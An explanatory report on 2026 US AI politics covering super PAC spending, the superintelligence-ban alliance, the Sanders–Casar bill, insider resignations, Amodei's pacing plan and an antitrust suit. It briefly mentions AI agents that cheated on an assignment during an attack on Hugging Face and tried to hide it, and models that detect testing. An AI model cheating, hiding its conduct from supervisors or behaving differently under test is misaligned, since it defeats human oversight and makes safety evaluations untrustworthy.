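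The most widely quoted result of the election combines AI and crypto spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. About $64 million of that went to the crypto industry's campaign to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown's win was a major defeat for the crypto industry, but it is weak evidence about the AI industry's super PACs.

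AI groups had spent money in nine of those twelve races. The table shows each group's record separately and includes the Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative family organizations' group, which belongs to neither network.

| Race | Group | Spending | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
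| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
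| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan. The table suggests a weaker result. The AI group involved lost in seven of the nine candidates' races, and five of those seven losses were by groups that have campaigned for stronger AI rules. The losing candidates all belonged to the same party.

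Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Zimmermann (*Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026) read the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Leading the Future had spent half its money supporting Republicans, so it would probably have lost some close races even if no voter had thought about AI.

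Voters expressed a view on AI more directly in 41 local and state ballot measures about data centers, and Stan reports that they rejected the data centers in 40. These results are better evidence of public opinion than any candidate's defeat because people were voting on the data centers themselves. But they concern construction, electricity and land, and are weak evidence of whether the same voters want the federal government to test frontier models.

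The networks' high success rates are no more informative, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win anyway, as the technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich pointed out to Fortune. By July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, while every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had won.

Fairshake's record shows how misleading a overall win rate can be. The group claimed success in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, just over half. According to White's *Election results*, her tracker counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. Nobody has published the same breakdown for each AI network, and with so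 few close races it would not prove much.

Money spent on safe seats may still influence legislation. Apart from the Bores and Graham races, Leading the Future spent about $24 million on 48 races, an average of about $500,000 per race. The spending probably changed very few results, but the winners will vote on preemption, and many of them now have a reason to listen to the network's donors.

The position of the Alliance for a Better Future, one of the smaller groups, is less clear after the election than before it. The Alliance had promised to fight legal amnesty for AI companies, but White describes an advertisement it ran in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate the technology "for their benefit." The Alliance may have chosen this argument to suit a Republican audience, since both larger networks also tailored their arguments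 to their audiences.

### Should safety money stay in a few hands?

Far more money is likely to arrive before the next election. Many employees of frontier developers care about AI safety, and they will become very rich as their companies go public. In "The Flood," written after the New York primary, Leicht argues that this money will do little good if it all goes through the few advocacy groups that exist now.

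Leicht's first reason is that concentrated spending attracts opposition. When safety money comes from one recognizable network, opponents know whom to attack and can raise money by pointing to it. The two networks also compete to be the one politicians fear, so if one endorses a candidate, the other gains by defeating them. He thinks the side trying to defeat a candidate needs only a fraction of what the candidate's supporters spend, because attention itself does much to hurt the candidate. Spending more then increases resistance instead of influence.

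Leicht also worries that a tight cluster of funders with roots in effective altruism and allies mostly on the left starts to look like a party faction. A Republican presidential candidate who likes the idea of rules for frontier models might still refuse to be seen with that cluster, and so might a Democrat who is friendly to the technology industry. Yet a federal law will need support from both parties. As Leicht expected, the election produced a divided government for 2027, with a Democratic Congress and Trump in the White House.

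The existing groups also have commitments to the unions, child-safety groups and populists who joined them in defeating the ban on state AI laws. Most of these allies would never give up state laws in return for rules on frontier models. When a draft bill offered roughly that trade in June, leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran ads against its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan. Leicht considers this a reasonable bet, but he doesn't want the whole movement to depend on it.

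Leicht therefore wants "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", with separate organizations for national security hawks, free-market moderates, left-wing populists and others, each with its own staff and arguments. These groups would sometimes fight each other, which he accepts because he thinks that no one yet knows which safety policy is best and that a united movement might get the wrong one enacted.

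Supporters of concentrating political money in a single organization say that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority in Congress against labor, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. They argue that one organization with one strategy can find where pressure is effective and direct all its resources there. Leicht takes this argument seriously but replies that political money has diminishing returns. Once a politician has a message that works and a reason to stick to it, another million dollars adds little, and $19 million was not enough to elect Bores.

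Concentration has another advantage, which Leicht mentions briefly. A legislator considering sponsoring a strict AI bill wants to know that somebody will help if Leading the Future attacks. Public First's $13 million for Bores made a promise of such help believable, even though he lost. Ten small groups with different aims could not easily make the same promise.

The spending records support Leicht's argument less than the New York race suggests. Leading the Future opposed only Bores, so it attacked no one in the other thirteen races Public First entered. Both networks supported the same Senate candidate in Oklahoma, Republican Kevin Hern. The claim that a small spender can defeat a large one also looks weaker once the Manhattan total includes Bloomberg's money.

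Public First also did not spend like a Democratic organization. Excluding Bores, it spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Leicht could answer that he is concerned with how the movement looks, and that the only race most people heard about was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. That is a fair answer, but it is a reason to avoid high-profile races, which a single network could also do.

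Democratic organizers founded the Guardrails Alliance with money from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Another super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 to support Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who later defeated Evans in Colorado. Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, but the group works mainly on AI regulation.

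Whether AI company staff should finance the campaign for AI rules remains an open question. Critics suspect that Anthropic favors policies that would benefit its business, in which its employees own shares. Sincere fear and self-interest explain the donations about equally well, which is the usual difficulty with Yandle's theory.

Leicht admits that readers may find his plan "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist." He answers that the money is coming anyway and will do less damage if it is spread widely. This makes sense as a tactic, but it doesn't justify giving a few hundred wealthy people so much say over the laws that govern their own employers. The question could divide the coalition, because Public Citizen, which signed the September letter to the Senate with the safety groups, has spent the year campaigning against what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs.

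### OpenAI and the child-safety groups

A company can also join some of its critics instead of outspending them. In October 2025 California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from AI chatbots. Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, and the next month the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to enact the protections without the governor's approval. OpenAI responded with a rival initiative. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

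OpenAI would have struggled to defeat a ballot initiative on protecting children, and the compromise let it help write the rules. Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a very rich opponent and could expect its rules to pass sooner. OpenAI, the bootlegger in Yandle's terms, had offered to pay for the campaign of Common Sense Media, the Baptist.

Other child-safety advocates objected, and several groups signed an open letter saying the initiative would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age verification. After meeting them in February, Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the initiative on hold and sought a bill in the state legislature instead. A new political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, would campaign for the bill. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the committee and was its only funder as of April.

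The first emails inviting child-safety organizations to support the initiative did not mention OpenAI. In March the coalition asked some of the same organizations to endorse a list of policy priorities, and again some did not realize how large OpenAI's role was. At least two withdrew when they found out. The priorities were vague and uncontroversial, so the groups left because of OpenAI's funding and how they had learned of it.

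An offer like OpenAI's threatens a coalition for regulation more than attack advertisements do. Leading the Future's attack on Bores united its opponents and helped them raise money, whereas OpenAI's offer divided child-safety groups over how much liability to give up. Yet Common Sense Media did not become loyal to OpenAI on other questions. In September it signed the joint letter to the Senate with the AI safety groups.

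## The left-right campaign against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, built public pressure on Congress while the AI super PACs tried to influence who would be elected to it. The institute persuaded unions, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right to demand that nobody build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In September 2026 the campaign put Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on the same stage, and eight days later Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

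### The statement and the declaration

The institute's October 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The wording appears in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, the prohibition would have no fixed end date, but companies could keep training stronger models that fell short of superintelligence.

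According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the first signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates and former Irish president Mary Robinson. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

A longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), followed on March 4. Its backers had drafted it at several workshops and ratified it at a New Orleans meeting that the Future of Life Institute dates to January 26–28. One of its 33 principles repeats the October demand almost word for word. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI copy itself or resist shutdown.

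The rest of the declaration addresses other groups' concerns. Chatbots, like drugs, would have to pass tests before release, including for effects such as suicidal thoughts. Decisions about how AI transforms work would need democratic support. AI could not become a legal person or replace family, friends and faith communities. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. No principle covers China, data centers, chip exports or the survival of state laws, so the signers did not have to settle the questions that divide them most.

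| Part of the alliance | Organizations that signed | Individuals who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation |
| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Johnnie Moore of the Congress; Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals |
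| Conservatives | Institute for Family Studies, Humans First, Alliance for Secure AI | Bannon, Beck, former Republican congressman Jeff Denham |
| Democrats and progressive critics | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause | Rice, Ralph Nader, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation |
| AI safety advocates | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode | Bengio, computer scientist Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon |

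Some of these names represent less support than they seem to. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO did not. Kim signed as an individual, and his association is not on the list of organizations. No building-trades union signed. The full list includes hundreds of organizations, among them many small firms and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, so its length proves little. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

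In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters surveyed in February wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The institute had an interest in the result, and it asked respondents to choose between opposing statements, a method that can leave out a policy's costs. Americans split over slowing AI down when Politico's poll mentioned falling behind China. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which also signed the declaration, found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Many people apparently favor the ban when asked about it but care more about other things.

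The institute also budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which began in February and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The directive was a concrete result of the institute's work with conservatives, but it concerned chatbots rather than superintelligence.

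### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Pro-Human Assembly took place in Washington on September 15, 2026. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) described its purpose as getting Congress to act faster. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that several hundred people attended.

Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and said it belonged to neither party. He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he told AI executives to stop paying for super PACs that attack candidates who want guardrails. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore."

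Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following week, and Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with him to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, with "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon wanted this done before the country turned to regulating AI at home.

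The two plans overlap a little, because Sanders's bill also lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. But Bannon's quarantine would rule out offering China chips in return for a treaty. If domestic rules must also wait until China is cut off, they may be delayed for a long time, since smugglers have been evading chip controls for years.

The disagreement only roughly follows party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, the conservative who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called on September 2 for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. His position on China is closer to Sanders's than to Bannon's.

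Neither Bannon nor Sanders got what he wanted from Trump, who told the United Nations a week later that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." This was a bigger setback for Bannon, who wanted the restrictions to come from Trump. Sanders gained an ally in the Senate when Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

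### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents looked for answers to an assignment and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors also argued that they were holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes commitments by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind.

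According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The final text is narrower and would not ban an AI merely for being as capable as people.

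The bill would work in stages:

1. Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence, and this ban is permanent.
2. Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once.
3. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, writes safety rules. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and the rules are clear.
4. After that, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

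The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means losing the legal right to exist.

The threshold for the pause is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and California's SB 53, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded it. Casar correctly stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, but it would stop work far below the 2026 frontier. The pause also has no deadline. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

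Both definitions would be hard to apply. Officials would have to decide which tasks count, whether to compare a system with average people or with experts, and how to test for an ability to overthrow humanity without letting the system use it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had one of these characteristics, if hiding their cheating from supervisors counts as deception.

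Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one hasn't passed by then, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it.

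### Protests, data centers and an attack

The campaign's polls and endorsements reached far more people than its street protests. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most were men, and nearly all were white. Speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development.

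The protesters wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company paused too. Executives had already come close to this. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until somebody arranges for the others to stop, and only governments can plausibly do that.

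Early on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Other AI safety advocates also condemned the attack, while many social media users with no link to the movement cheered it.

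The attack raised the question of whether warnings of extinction encourage violence. The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

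Transformer argues that organizing makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced comparable attacks on oil executives. This is plausible but unproven. The man accused of the attack had used the chat server of an organized, nonviolent group. But a group cannot screen everyone who posts on a public server, and one case shows little about how organizing affects thousands of others.

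Opposition to data centers has a much larger following than the campaign against superintelligence. By March 2026, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere had temporarily banned construction, and at least 11 states were considering similar policies, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a Guardian report on Sanders's office website. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium that month. Their bill quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement, linking the fear of losing control of AI to a campaign about power bills and land. Bannon also opposes the data centers.

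Opposition to data centers gives people worried about superintelligence strong but imprecise support. A shortage of computing power would slow the training of frontier models, but it would also slow hospitals and shops that use AI. Neighbors who object to noise or higher electricity prices may be satisfied if the developer builds in another county, which would not make AI safer. A national moratorium would also drive the building trades out of the alliance.

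### Is the alliance too broad?

Critics suspect that so many people could sign the declaration because it leaves hard questions open. It does not define superintelligence or explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The Intelligibberish commentary *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* calls this ambiguity the declaration's biggest weakness and suggests that the organizers may have needed it to hold the coalition together.

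The organizers can reasonably reply that legislators write definitions and that a public statement only has to show them that people want a law. The test is whether signers still support a law once someone writes the details. Steinhauser, whose group signed the declaration, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary." He may have had good reason to hesitate apart from the penalties, because the bill makes the prohibition permanent, whereas the declaration would let scientists and the public lift it one day.

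The call for a ban on superintelligence attracted a broader alliance than the September 16 letter to the Senate, in which organizations negotiating over legislation did not ask for a ban. The Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies had all signed the declaration. When they wrote to senators about a bill, the day after the assembly, they asked for binding standards, audits and room for state laws. None of the declaration's unions joined them.

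Anton Leicht worries about what the new allies will want in return. A movement that takes on every complaint about AI may become what he calls an "omnicause," whose leaders give up their demands on extinction risk first when they negotiate. He argues that child safety and data center moratoriums can draw crowds but are not necessarily good policy against catastrophe. Some allies also oppose measures that safety advocates consider necessary. Bannon, for example, opposes a treaty with China.

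Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, replies that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and can only gain power by joining groups that have voters. He says Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever shows up. Sherman similarly argues for taking "side roads" through worries about children and jobs. The Seismic poll supports their argument, since a concern that ranks last with the public is unlikely to move Congress on its own.

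The September letter is also evidence against Leicht's fear. It still focused on catastrophic risk, and the demands that were dropped were mostly about present harms. But professional staff at established organizations probably negotiated that letter. A mass movement would be harder to steer, and the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 included many people who did not care about superintelligence.

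### Why organizing started late

Another criticism is that AI safety advocates neglected the public for years. Transformer reports that they preferred long technical essays and private meetings with officials, and left others to organize popular anger about AI. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts named overly theoretical arguments and insularity as the field's main mistakes. The field also has few women, although a 2025 Seismic report found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

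Advocates were cautious early on because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which spread the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity, may have helped start one, since it was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. This argument for caution became much weaker once ChatGPT had made the race public.

Leicht still doubts that a mass movement is wise. He thinks the cause has two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He admits to Transformer that there is a wide gap between what insiders and everyone else know about AI and says, "I don't have a solution to it." The attack on Altman's house shows why he worries about credibility. But the public would have gotten involved even if AI safety groups had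 stayed quiet, since most people opposing data centers didn't need those groups to recruit them.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's most insular figures, had treated persuading the public as a distraction for decades before they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience. In February 2026 they met Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley, seven months before he announced his bill.

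## Warnings from inside the AI companies

On September 8, 2026, a week before Sanders and Bannon shared a stage, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Colleagues who were staying at the company publicly agreed with him. The belief that AI might end humanity is older than the industry's products, and it helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic.

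### Where the belief came from

Critics call this outlook "doomer" culture. Much of it took shape on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who called themselves rationalists and wanted to reason more accurately. Rationalists try to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, so they asked one another how likely AI was to destroy humanity. They called the answer "p(doom)," half as a joke, and the habit of estimating it spread through the AI companies. Effective altruists mixed with the rationalists and, as Transformer reports, brought a lot of talent and money into early AI safety research.

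A p(doom) is hard to interpret. Some people count only extinction, while others include any permanent loss of human power. Some estimate the risk over the next ten years, and others over all time. Nobody can check these forecasts against past cases, either. The figure is useful as a sign of how worried an informed person is, but it is not a measured failure rate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He builds AI because he thinks the chance depends on who builds it and how.

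### Why worried people built it anyway

Sam Altman reasoned similarly before he helped found OpenAI. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Altman has since said that Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, was critical to the decision to start it.

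Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, then left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had cofounded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Amodei writes that the founders expected a careful company to make the whole industry safer, partly by publishing methods that others could copy.

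The argument assumes that someone will build the technology anyway, and that one more competitor won't make the others much more reckless. An example with invented numbers shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a rival builds advanced AI first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it finishes first half the time, with a 10% risk. The overall risk falls to 15% if the rival behaves as before. But if the competition makes the rival rush and raises its risk to 30%, the overall risk is 20% again (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%). If the rival's risk rises to 40%, the overall risk is 25%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

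Amodei answers that good practices spread, a process he calls a "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its development of stronger models to its safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

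But competition has also pushed Anthropic to loosen that policy. In February 2026 it abandoned one of the policy's unilateral commitments, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the field.

By July, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It describes intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It also asks the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

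### The resignations

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Only four months of that was at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to get worse: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

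Coxon gave a firsthand account of what his colleagues at Anthropic believe and the pressure they work under. He wrote in his post that executives express more fear in private than to the press. He did not reveal any misconduct at the company.

The strongest support came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so his estimate is about future models.

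Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people inside the industry had been saying such things for years. This post drew more than 115 million views by the next day. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had probably made the danger easier to imagine, and confirmation from current employees made the post harder to dismiss. The writer Cal Newport found the employees' replies more shocking than the resignation.

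In October David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's approach of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems get more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

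Robinson wants AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below about 1 in 10,000 per year. Hubinger's 10% estimate, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1% per year, a hundred times the regulators' target and for a far worse outcome. The comparison is loose because the nuclear figure comes from engineers who analyze how known parts fail. Nobody can yet do that for a frontier model, which is a reason for Robinson's concern.

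On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who stay can answer that someone less careful would take their place. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made the same argument for starting their companies, and it has a similar weakness when employees use it to justify staying. A worried employee may prevent some mistakes, but their work also helps the company race, and their presence reassures customers and regulators. Leaving has a drawback too, because a former employee's knowledge of unreleased models soon goes out of date.

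### How Washington responded

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a week after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

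The post probably made these senators more impatient, but it did not create their alliance, since Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed AI rules together in 2023. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were also questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack that same week. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). That proposal, too, responds more directly to the attacks than to anyone's resignation.

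Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Effects in Washington from Robinson's departure or Bengio's essay are harder to find.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face attack, because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across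 the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He does not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
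2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them for such behavior was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is fair for technical research but less convincing for regulation, since legislators could have used those three years to create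 the testing rules he now wants.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favorably on the day the essay appeared. Trump, by contrast, called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy," according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The White House instead offered self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord imposes no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting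 responsibility," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended similar steps for the industry. That comparison is generous, because an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. His other two steps had made little progress. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), though the White House did arrange a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

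### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when the other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. They trace the coordination back to the July staff statement. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly cheats customers, just as an agreement to raise prices would.

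The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of extinction and says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the most powerful companies control its safety.

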